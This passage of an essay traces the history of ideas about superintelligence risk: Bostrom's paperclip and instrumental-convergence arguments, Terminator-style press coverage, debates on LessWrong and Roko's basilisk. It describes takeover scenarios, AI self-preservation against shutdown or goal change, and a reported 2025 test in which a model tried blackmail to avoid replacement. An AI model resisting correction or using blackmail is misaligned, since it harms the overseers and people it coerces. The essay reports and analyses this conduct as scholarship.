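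Engineers could prevent a takeover driven by hatred or resentment by building machines without human emotions. But Eden thinks a superintelligence without such emotions is the more serious risk, because nothing in it would make it care what happens to us.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saw no reason to expect a machine to want freedom. People are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and feel no urge to revolt. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) borrowed an example from Yudkowsky to explain why people find such a mind hard to imagine. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the insect would find her attractive because the artist did. A real alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or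 its young, but an AI need not care about any of these.

### The paperclip argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the best-known example of an indifferent superintelligence. Well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. It has no hostility toward people, but they live on material that it can use.

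The argument behind the example depends on three claims: that a machine can be extremely capable whatever its goal is, that most goals give it a reason to acquire resources, and that few of the goals it might have would leave people safe.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle a mind of almost any ability could have almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Many people object that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking.

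He answers that knowing what is right may not make anyone want to do it, as David Hume thought. Even if Hume was wrong, and anyone who fully understands morality is moved by it, a machine might plan brilliantly without understanding morality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but such a man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

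This reply shows that an intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but not that one is likely to. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't address how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the objection that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds. Engineers will choose what to build, and today they train their systems on human writing, which makes a mind that cares only about paperclips seem less likely than it did in 2003.

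Bostrom calls the claim about resources instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually be better able to achieve it if the machine continues to exist, keeps that goal, and has more matter and energy. One objection is that a modest goal needs only modest resources.

Bostrom considers a machine programmed to make just 32 paperclips, which scores 1 for success and 0 for failure and calculates a 99.9 per cent chance that it has succeeded. Another round of inspection that raised this to 99.99 per cent would add 0.0009 to its expected score. If inspection carries no penalty and the machine has no better way to raise its score, it will keep inspecting and acquiring equipment to inspect with. If the programmers subtract 0.001 for each inspection, it stops. A modest goal can therefore be safe if the programmers also penalise side effects, but they would have to think of all the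 side effects that matter.

Bostrom is also mainly concerned with a superintelligence that has no serious rivals. Expansion might not be worthwhile for a machine that faced others of similar power, or that had no efficient way to turn raw matter into something useful. Several companies now have AI systems of roughly similar ability, so it is far from certain that one machine would ever be in that position.

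The last claim is that it would be hard to give an AI human values. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with anything like human values. Eden suggests that even a machine told to do the best thing for humanity might put everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. To avoid this, its designers would have to include freedom and everything else people would miss in its goal.

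A common response is that a superintelligence would know that nobody wanted this. Bostrom agrees, and proposes in the 2003 paper that we could ask the machine to work out what we really meant. But it would act on the answer only if its initial goal led it to, so the programmers would still need to get that goal right. Current language models are strong evidence that a machine can understand ordinary requests without a written definition of human values. The remaining problem is making it act on that understanding reliably, including when it is powerful and nobody is checking.

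Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that we can't yet solve some of the problems AI presents, but says that we can rationally expect to solve some problems before we know how. That is true of many engineering problems, but it is less comforting for superintelligence because engineers usually learn from failures, and they couldn't try again if a superintelligence thwarted every attempt to correct it.

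Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because he thought that someone would probably build one sooner or later, and that it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects that this literature treats the danger as a technical problem and ignores politics. In his thought experiment, engineers have already learned to give machines the goals they intend. But companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster and drive out their competitors, so an economy run by AI comes to pursue growth at any cost, although no programmer chose that goal. People could suffer terribly without any human or machine wishing them harm. Preventing this would require changing the economic rules, because programmers could not fix it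 by writing a better goal.

### Cambridge's "Terminator centre"

Headlines differed most from the warnings they reported when Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The centre would study threats to human survival from AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. The university's announcement of the plan on 25 November 2012 does not mention a machine uprising.

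BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* presented the threat as a robot revolt in its headline. It used a picture of the Terminator, with a caption explaining that in the film the machines start to turn on humans. At the end of the article, Price warned about machines that are "not malicious" but whose interests don't include people.

The BBC's version spread to The Next Web, where *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) credits the BBC and says that the centre plans, "believe it or not", to study robots taking over the world "Terminator style". Anders Sandberg's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, collects more headlines, including one announcing a "Terminator centre" and another in which Cambridge "boffins" warned that you are more likely to die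 from robots than from cancer. Tallinn had told Price that, in his gloomier moods, he thought an AI accident was a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. The headline presented his remark as a scientific finding and replaced the AI accident with robots.

Other editors chose better headlines. The Associated Press story by Hui (2012) had a sober one, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*. The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?* was lurid but implied no motive. The science-fiction site io9 put Price's distinction in its headline, *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, began with robots that escape our control but listed them alongside nuclear war and laboratory-designed plagues.

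Price tried again two months later in the *New York Times*. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), he said that the main threat might come from "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals such as making IKEA furniture. Such a machine might discover that it could make far more furniture by taking over resources that people depend on. He wrote that nobody expects a furniture factory to do philosophy, but that this doesn't make it less dangerous. He also said that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn.

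### Barrat, Hawking and Musk

In *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, the documentary film-maker James Barrat argued that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without hating it. He took the title from Good's remark about the last invention people need ever make. *Smithsonian* magazine headed its interview with him "What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?", which implies betrayal. The line below the headline was more accurate, warning that nobody could guarantee the machine would be benevolent. Barrat's own subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, also contributed to the alarm.

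The film *Transcendence* opened in April 2014. Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher whom anti-technology extremists shoot with a radioactive bullet. His wife uploads his mind before he dies. The upload invents nanotechnology and heals the sick, but it also connects the people it heals to itself. Its frightened opponents destroy it with a computer virus that also brings down the world's networks, and the ending suggests that Caster meant well all along. The film illustrates neither hostile robots nor indifferent superintelligence well, because its superintelligence is a man who loves his wife.

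In May 2014, the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the film *Transcendence* to introduce an article in *The Independent*, "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence". They wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so could be our worst mistake ever. They expected great benefits from AI, discussed autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and said that an intelligence explosion might not happen as it does in the film. They thought the long-term question was whether anyone could control AI at all. They argued that we would prepare if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades, but that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was preparing for AI.

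The Independent ran the article with a calm headline and a photograph of Hawking. It credited only Hawking, although Russell was the author who had written a standard textbook on AI. Other people added the robot imagery. The blogger Wei shared an earlier version in *We should take Skynet seriously*, a title that refers to the computer in *The Terminator*, which the Independent article never mentions. The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014) has a picture of a Reaper combat drone, which fits the article's paragraph on weapons, although a person flies a Reaper by remote control. In a notice on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website, Moss (2014) described the article simply as a call for more research.

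When CNBC asked Elon Musk in June 2014 why he had invested in AI companies, he said he wanted to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology and brought up *The Terminator* himself. In August he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, the book "famously freaked out" Musk. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water.

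*The Washington Post* used Musk's demon comparison in its headline, while *The Guardian* used his description of AI as our biggest existential threat. Both quoted him accurately, but neither headline mentioned that he had said in the same answer that some regulatory oversight might be wise. Musk's story was about people who overestimate their control, which is close to Bostrom's point, but a demon also suggests extreme malice.

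In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark quoted in Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016). He thought a machine might redesign itself at an increasing rate and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He feared that people would lose to a more capable machine, not a malicious one. The BBC's headline, that AI could end mankind, reflected this fear accurately but left out his view that the simple AI of the time was useful.

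In 2012 journalists added a hostile robot to a warning that explicitly excluded one, but by 2014 the people giving the warnings sometimes mentioned the film or the demon themselves.

### Publicity and ridicule

Sandberg thought the robot pictures did harm because of what he called the silliness heuristic. As he explained on Practical Ethics, people judge from the surface of a message whether it is worth considering, and if it looks silly they never ask whether experts agree with it. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, for example, Hill, a columnist in a Canadian local paper who had read the BBC report, found three of the centre's four subjects perfectly reasonable, but the fourth struck him as science fiction, mildly paranoid or worse. In The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, a mock letter congratulates the founders on taking "James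 Cameron's robot holocaust seriously".

Eden makes the stronger claim that the films disrupted the debate among people who should have known better. He says that critics "often attack the plot of films", and that some even attributed those plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from them. His two examples, articles in *The Guardian* and *Ars Technica*, are decent evidence about journalism but don't show how many scientists made the same mistake.

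Many critics had objections that were unrelated to Hollywood films. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), one leading researcher says that he doesn't worry about hostile AI for the same reason that he doesn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He means that the danger is remote, and different press photographs would not have answered that objection. Yampolskiy sorts about 35 objections to AI risk into a chart, and only one of them, "Anti-Media Bias", is obviously about press coverage. He also quotes critics who dismissed "Terminator-like fantasies", but that phrase comes from a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, so the 2012 coverage cannot have caused it.

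The pictures attracted some attention. The LessWrong user who posted *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) had first heard of the centre only an hour earlier, although the same website had announced it in April. If the headlines brought news of the centre even to a LessWrong user, they must have reached many people who had never visited the site. But BioEdge's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* reports that the *Transcendence* article received only modest attention, despite the film, Hawking's name and its appearance in two major publications.

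In the early 2020s skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the comparison with *The Terminator*, pointing out that Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when they panic and try to shut it down. Bostrom expects this kind of self-preservation from almost any capable machine with a goal. Skluug thought that people confuse their listeners when they say AI risk is nothing like the film and then describe machines killing everyone. He also cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who believes that the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to win support for tracking asteroids.

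This is right about Skynet's motive, and it makes the usual complaint about the film less convincing. But few readers who saw a metal skull with red eyes would have thought of instrumental convergence. The film also gives humans a fair chance of winning. Intelligence Explosion's *Not Built to Think About AI*, a 2011 web page by a writer worried about AI risk, notes that a story is dull if humans suddenly lose. Someone who learned about AI from *The Terminator* might expect to see the enemy coming and have time to organise a resistance. The asteroid comparison is weaker too, because astronomers could point to a comet that had just hit Jupiter, while AI researchers in 2012 had no similar event to show.

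The people at the institutes seem to have decided they could do without the robots. In the LessWrong discussion *Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI and paperclip AI*, a member of CSER wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute had spent a couple of years building a list of "safe hands" journalists, and that its publicity had become better and more consistent. This was probably sensible, because CSER needed respect from scientists and funders more than recognition, and the film made respect harder to get.

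Later research on communication mostly supports this. Yampolskiy relays one research project's advice to avoid science-fiction stories when introducing people to AI risk, unless the added interest is likely to outweigh the loss of credibility. The same project found that most ways of explaining the risk worked and did not backfire, so mentioning *The Terminator* probably does not ruin a speaker's argument, though there are better ways to begin.

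Recent work has examined whether frightening stories about AI crowd out other worries. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, connect this question to the idea that people have a limited pool of worry, so a gripping danger may leave less for duller ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a similar idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI as a catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The headlines didn't feature killer robots, so the experiments don't measure what pictures of them add.

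The contrast between film and reality has also become less clear. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 language models by giving them control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one test, emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not show how often a model would do this at work. Blackmail does not require hatred, and neither did Skynet's attack on humanity. But language models learn from human writing, including many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour was strategy and how much was imitation.

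## Online communities and the charge of being a cult

People had been arguing about the singularity online for more than a decade before any newspaper illustrated the subject with a picture of the Terminator. The arguments began on a few mailing lists and blogs where many participants knew one another. Users of larger forums then joined in, often to mock the arguments. Around 2012, John Maxwell pointed out in *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/SI* that people were searching Google for "less wrong cult" and "singularity institute cult" with some frequency.

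### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The Extropians, the optimistic transhumanists of the 1990s, debated Vinge's singularity on their email list from 6 to 19 September 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson names the people he invited, including I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen. The messages in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) come from only eight people, including Vinge and Yudkowsky but not Good, Minsky or Dyson.

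Yudkowsky later ran his own mailing list, SL4, named after "shock level four", his label for the most startling ideas about the future. From 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning that he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 he moved his essays, the Sequences, to LessWrong. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement*, some of LessWrong's first members were recruited from SL4. Many others came to read about cognitive biases and found that Yudkowsky was also worried about superintelligence.

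*2014 Survey Results* reports how 1,503 LessWrong readers found the site. About 14 per cent had been there since the Overcoming Bias days, 31 per cent had followed a link, and 26 per cent had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. Only 25 people said they came from Reddit and 20 from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, although both sites are large.

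Other online venues for enthusiasts of Kurzweil's forecasts included his website KurzweilAI and several transhumanist blogs. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked members to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month.

Most people on general forums met the idea through a magazine article. *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi*, an August 2004 post by foobsr on the technology forum Slashdot, described a *Popular Science* piece and drew 603 comments. *IEEE Spectrum*'s special issue reached two forums on 3 June 2008, through *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008) on MetaFilter and *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity* (jbcarr83, 2008) on Slashdot. The Slashdot summary described most of the articles as predicting that the singularity would happen, but Geraci concluded the opposite from the same issue. Slashdot users wrote 483 comments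 under the summary, and those who hadn't opened the magazine were arguing about the summary.

### Believers, scoffers and reluctant sympathisers

MetaFilter is a general-interest forum where members post links and discuss them. On 4 January 2010 a member posted *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme* (2010), a link to Marc Stiegler's 1989 story about a woman who lives through the singularity. The member had found it on Reddit. The most popular reply was "HALP I ACCIDENTALLY DOWNLOADED MY CONSCIOUSNESS TO AN N-GAGE", a reference to a failed phone and games console. In the next most popular, a member predicted that "this singularity stuff will seem hilarious when the oil runs out", and another reply was only the words "nerd rapture."

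Some commenters in the thread were believers. One thought that the forecasts seemed "on track with projections" and that people would know in ten years whether they were right. Another thought superintelligence was probably possible and would "bet on the Apocalypse," because killing people would take far fewer resources than making them blissful. A third disliked the story, perhaps from "reading a great deal by Eliezer Yudkowsky" about how AI could go wrong.

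Some readers objected mainly to the people associated with the singularity. One wished that the movement weren't "so riddled with self-styled geeks salivating at immortality and terminator arms." A long and popular comment attacked the story's hero, who keeps correcting the heroine about her own feelings. Readers who learned of the singularity through this story could easily dislike the idea without having any opinion about AI.

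KirkJobSluder, a sceptic in the same thread, said that after two centuries of incredible change people still fell in love, made money and cheated one another much as they had in Benjamin Franklin's day. Wrinkled Stumpskin replied that money, clothes, writing and agriculture had been changes on the scale of a singularity, and that a hunter-gatherer would struggle to understand how a magazine could tell someone which jumper would attract a mate. Neither argument had much bearing on machines smarter than people, because all the examples were the work of human minds.

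The mood was friendlier on 17 February, when Artw (2010), in *The Rapture of the Nerds*, posted a discussion between Vinge, Stross and two other science-fiction writers. Artw had scoffed at the idea in January, and now repeated Stross's remark that the singularity had been around the corner for a good twenty years. But the first reply began "Awesome" and discussed favourite authors, and the next commenter said that a video of robots building robots had given them "some future shock". MetaFilter users, at least, seemed to enjoy the singularity more as fiction than as a movement.

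By June, MetaFilter was discussing Singularity University in *Kamp Kurzweil* (2010). "Finally a religion atheists can get behind", wrote one member. Another found the idea "somewhat plausible" and appealing but the university "waaaaay too Scientology-esque". A third wanted no part of it, "Unless it really happens, in which case I'm totally there." KirkJobSluder again had the most serious objection. He argued that people could design a better transport system for the United States, but the country still relied on an eighty-year-old one because replacing it would be expensive and maintaining it was profitable. He thought a machine that designed better machines would face the same economic limits. That month John Horgan called Kurzweil and his followers a cult in *Scientific American*, according to the sceptics' blog Skepchick.

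Programmers discussed the risk more directly. On 30 October 2010 a Hacker News user, billswift (2010), posted *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research. Goertzel rejected the view that advanced AI would very probably end the human race unless its makers could first prove it safe. The first commenter doubted that an AI could improve itself explosively, because each better design would be harder to find than the last. Another replied that work on safe AI deserves support even if an explosion is unlikely, since even a small chance of destroying humanity is worth reducing. The last commenter asked whether Kurzweil was "the first Pope of this anti-science religion", although Goertzel's essay was about the Singularity Institute's fears rather than Kurzweil's optimism.

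The Hacker News thread had only 16 comments, but one linked to a LessWrong discussion of the essay that already had 66, and another linked to Hanson's response on Overcoming Bias. People who followed the links would have found a much longer argument, in which some of the institute's friends also criticized it.

Five years later, MetaFilter's *Trying to reduce the odds of a catastrophe by .0001%* (2015) opened with the statement that "the academic study of existential risk is being taken seriously" and led with the research centres at Cambridge and Oxford. A single post can't show that opinion on the forum had changed, but someone who wanted to present the subject respectfully could now cite universities.

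### Testing LessWrong against the charge

People use "cult" for anything from an enthusiastic fan club to a group that imprisons its members. An observer can check whether a group's members revere a leader and whether the group isolates them from other people, presses them for money, or punishes dissent. LessWrong users applied longer checklists, including one by the sociologist Eileen Barker, and reached opposite verdicts from the same list, partly because some items, such as being focused on a certain goal, also fit most charities.

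Reverence for a leader is the easiest to find. The site's page for newcomers said, "Some people consider the Sequences the most important work they have ever read." Maxwell thought that lines like this put people off, and suggested removing them. The 2014 survey found that 28 per cent of readers had finished all or almost all of the Sequences, and that readers' opinions on different questions tended to be correlated. People who accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defends in the Sequences, were more likely to agree with MIRI's mission, although the two have little to do with each other. The correlation was weak, at 0.26, so either opinion accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other.

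Readers also disagreed with Yudkowsky about priorities. When asked which global catastrophe was most likely, more chose an engineered pandemic (21 per cent) than unfriendly AI (16 per cent). Their median estimate for the date of the singularity was 2090, forty-five years later than Kurzweil's.

The survey shows little sign of isolation. About 66 per cent of respondents had never been to a meetup, and 77 per cent did not spend time with other members in person. But people closer to the Singularity Institute described a stronger influence. In the discussion under *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/SI*, the cryptographer Wei Dai, who had spent about a week at a house the institute ran, wrote that being surrounded by more altruistic people had shifted his values in obvious ways, though the effect largely wore off after he left. Another commenter had "sacrificed some very important relationships"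 to move to California. Nobody describes being forced, and plenty of people move for a job or a cause. Still, these accounts are closer to what outsiders feared than anything in the survey.

Of the 1,011 readers who answered the question about donations, at least three quarters had given nothing to MIRI or to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a related charity that taught workshops. The average gift was $512, so a few people must have given a great deal. Yudkowsky's pay in 2008 was $88,610, according to the institute's tax filing, which is comfortable but not lavish.

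Moral pressure is harder to measure than donations. The commenter cousin_it was alarmed that more and more people on LessWrong seemed to think "sacrificing their life to help build FAI [Friendly AI] is an ethical imperative". He thought rationality teachers should help students achieve their own goals. Wei Dai replied that teachers can hardly avoid changing their students' goals, because people want the respect of those around them. Both points seem right, and they apply to universities and political parties too. An anonymous commenter was stricter and wrote that a teacher who deliberately changed students' goals had failed, and that it was even worse if the new goal was to donate all their money to the teacher's organisation.

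The evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that LessWrong tolerated dissent. Holden Karnofsky's long critique of the Singularity Institute became one of the site's highest-voted posts in 2012. Readers in the 2014 survey rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 and its effectiveness at 3.2. Maxwell's post drew 247 comments, and in one of them a reader wrote, "I am sick to death of this damned topic." In *Open Thread, October 27* (2013), a reader asked how likely it was that LessWrong had brainwashed them. The reply was a checklist, and its first item was whether they had signed up to have their body frozen after death.

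On the other side, a researcher whom Yudkowsky had banned from his earlier forum in 2006 complained in 2012 that people from the institute still used the ban to discredit him. For several years, Yudkowsky also forbade all discussion of one argument.

The charge of being a cult is false for LessWrong's ordinary readers, a third of whom had never registered an account, but it is harder to dismiss for the few dozen people who lived and worked around the institute. A survey open to every reader shows very little about that smaller group, because their answers are far outnumbered by those of people who visited for a few minutes a day.

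### Roko's basilisk

A LessWrong user called Roko posted the forbidden argument. Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* dates the post to 23 July 2010 and gives its title as "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". LessWrong's wiki page, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, gives the same month. The Conversation's 2018 article *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* says "about ten years ago", which would put the post before LessWrong existed.

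Roko started from a puzzle in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so it is the right choice under causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so you will get $10 if you cooperate and only $1 if you defect.

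Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory as an alternative to handle cases like this. Under his theory, two players who know enough about each other can cooperate even though neither's choice causes the other's, and in principle even if they live centuries apart.

Roko saw that the same reasoning might allow blackmail. Suppose Alice can read the program of Bob, an AI that nobody has built yet, and learns that Bob will make her suffer unless she leaves him a large sum of money. If she is certain that Bob will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to pay him now.

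A benevolent superintelligence would want people to create it as early as possible, because it could prevent so much harm. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about the risks to humanity but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so reading the argument would put someone in danger. This is why the argument is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", the basilisk is an image that kills those who see it.

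Roko concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky favoured, one that acted on what people would want if they knew more, because it might punish those who had not helped to create it. He did not want anyone to obey such a machine.

Most LessWrong users who replied rejected the argument. Most people who accept causal decision theory, the most popular decision theory among specialists, would also reject it. By the time the AI exists, everyone has already donated or not, so torturing someone for a past decision would use up resources and would not change that decision.

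A defender can reply that the AI might follow a theory more like Yudkowsky's, but then Alice and Bob need very detailed knowledge of each other. Alice has to know that Bob will carry out the threat, even though he would do better to let her believe it and then not follow through. No human can read the program of a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried.

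Alice can also adopt a policy of never paying. If Bob can predict her as well as the argument requires, he can predict that too, and he gains nothing by threatening her. The basilisk therefore threatens only people who would give in to it. This reply is less secure than the others because nobody has proved that an ideal decision-maker would always refuse blackmail, but the basilisk argument fails if any one of its steps fails.

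A simpler objection to Roko's version is that a machine that tortured people for keeping some of their salary would not have humanity's values, so it would not be the benevolent AI in the argument. One can also imagine an AI that rewards its helpers and leaves everyone else alone, or one that punishes people for helping its rival. Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God in case he exists, has the same problem, because one can also imagine rival gods.

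### How the ban made it famous

Yudkowsky soon replied to Roko, calling him an idiot and telling readers not to think "IN SUFFICIENT DETAIL ABOUT SUPERINTELLIGENCES" that might blackmail them. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He then deleted the post and its comments.

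A few months later an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience and cranks, that LessWrong was hiding an idea so horrible that knowing it made it more likely to come true. The editor added, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage grew into a full article. Some of its editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he had been attacking them. LessWrong users could not correct this on their own site because Yudkowsky had banned the subject.

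The story reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when David Auerbach wrote about it for *Slate* under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", with a subheading about why techno-futurists were "so freaked out". Auerbach said that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises, and that this made the basilisk truly forbidden knowledge for them. He also quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk that November.

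Rob Bensinger objected in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that a "stew of rumors" had become a myth about what LessWrong believed, though he blamed much of this on the site's own moderation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Today's xkcd* wrote more bluntly that Yudkowsky had censored the basilisk for years and could hardly complain that people learned about it from RationalWiki.

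Critics never produced much evidence that the members were frightened. Their main evidence was the ban, which showed only what one man thought. Gwern, a prolific LessWrong writer, reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", which is consistent with Auerbach's "at least some" but not with the headline.

Yudkowsky's own view is less clear than either side suggests. He said in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's version, but feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading it. His original comment partly supports this, because in it he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try it knew the necessary details. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". An outsider reading that could reasonably conclude that he took the danger seriously. Attributing the belief to thousands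 of readers was much less reasonable, since most of them never saw the post.

Roko's post became perhaps the best-known thing LessWrong ever produced, apart from the Harry Potter story. It would probably have been forgotten among the site's many odd thought experiments if Yudkowsky had merely explained what was wrong with the argument instead of deleting the post. In a paper on dangerous information, Bostrom advised that "in many cases, the best response is no response", and the basilisk is a good example. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

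### The basilisk after 2014

The story has lasted longer than most of the arguments about it. In 2018 newspapers reported that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes had met because both had thought of the same pun on it. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, used the story in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* to study thought experiments about the singularity as a form of implicit religion.

Since 2025, Roko's basilisk has also appeared in accounts of the Zizians, a small breakaway group that investigators have linked to several killings. By March 2026, Wikipedia's article on the basilisk included a remark about the group by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR. She thought that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death already went some way towards "doomsday cult dynamics". Her remark deserves more weight than a joke on MetaFilter because she knew the inner circle well. But the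 Zizians had fallen out with CFAR and protested against it in 2019, so the killings are poor evidence about the people who read LessWrong in 2012.

Other writers use the basilisk to discredit Yudkowsky's later arguments. The critical essay *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build superintelligence. The essay calls the basilisk a belief "even more unhinged than it sounds" and notes that it came from Yudkowsky's website. He founded the site but rejected Roko's argument. The book also opposes building the kind of machine that, in Roko's argument, would punish people for not helping to build it.

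## What press counts and polls show about public opinion

Press counts and polls give a better idea of what ordinary people read and believed than cover stories and forum arguments, which came from a small and unusual group. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) measured how the *New York Times* had written about AI over thirty years. Polling organisations asked Americans what they expected or feared from future technology. Most of this evidence is indirect, because the pollsters didn't ask about the singularity by name, and Fast and Horvitz included it only as two items on a long list.

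### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz collected the more than 3 million articles that the newspaper published between 1986 and mid-2016. They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in total. For each paragraph, they paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents each to rate how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also ticked any specific hopes and concerns they found in the paragraph.

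The list of hopes and concerns separated ideas that journalists often mixed together. It had one label for a good singularity, which brought benefits such as immortality, and another for a bad one, which replaced or killed people. Merging with machines had its own good and bad labels, and loss of control over AI, as with Skynet, was another concern. The labels still overlapped, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would be both a bad singularity and a loss of control.

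AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't know what caused the rise, but they note that it followed a revival of neural nets and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. The rise began more than a year before the *Time* cover on immortality, so the cover cannot have started it.

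Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also became more common, as did hopes for healthcare and for merging with AI. Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a concern if a single paragraph did, so a mostly hopeful article with a paragraph on annihilation, like Grossman's in *Time*, could count as both optimistic and worried.

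The *Times*'s own subject keywords also changed. Between 2010 and 2015, "doomsday" was among those most closely associated with AI, along with "driverless vehicles" and "empathy". The association with science fiction had peaked in the early 1990s and was weaker by 2012.

Fast and Horvitz chart the two singularity labels but give no figures for them and don't discuss either trend, although they comment on most of the others. Their results therefore don't establish whether the newspaper's readers saw the singularity described as good more often than as bad.

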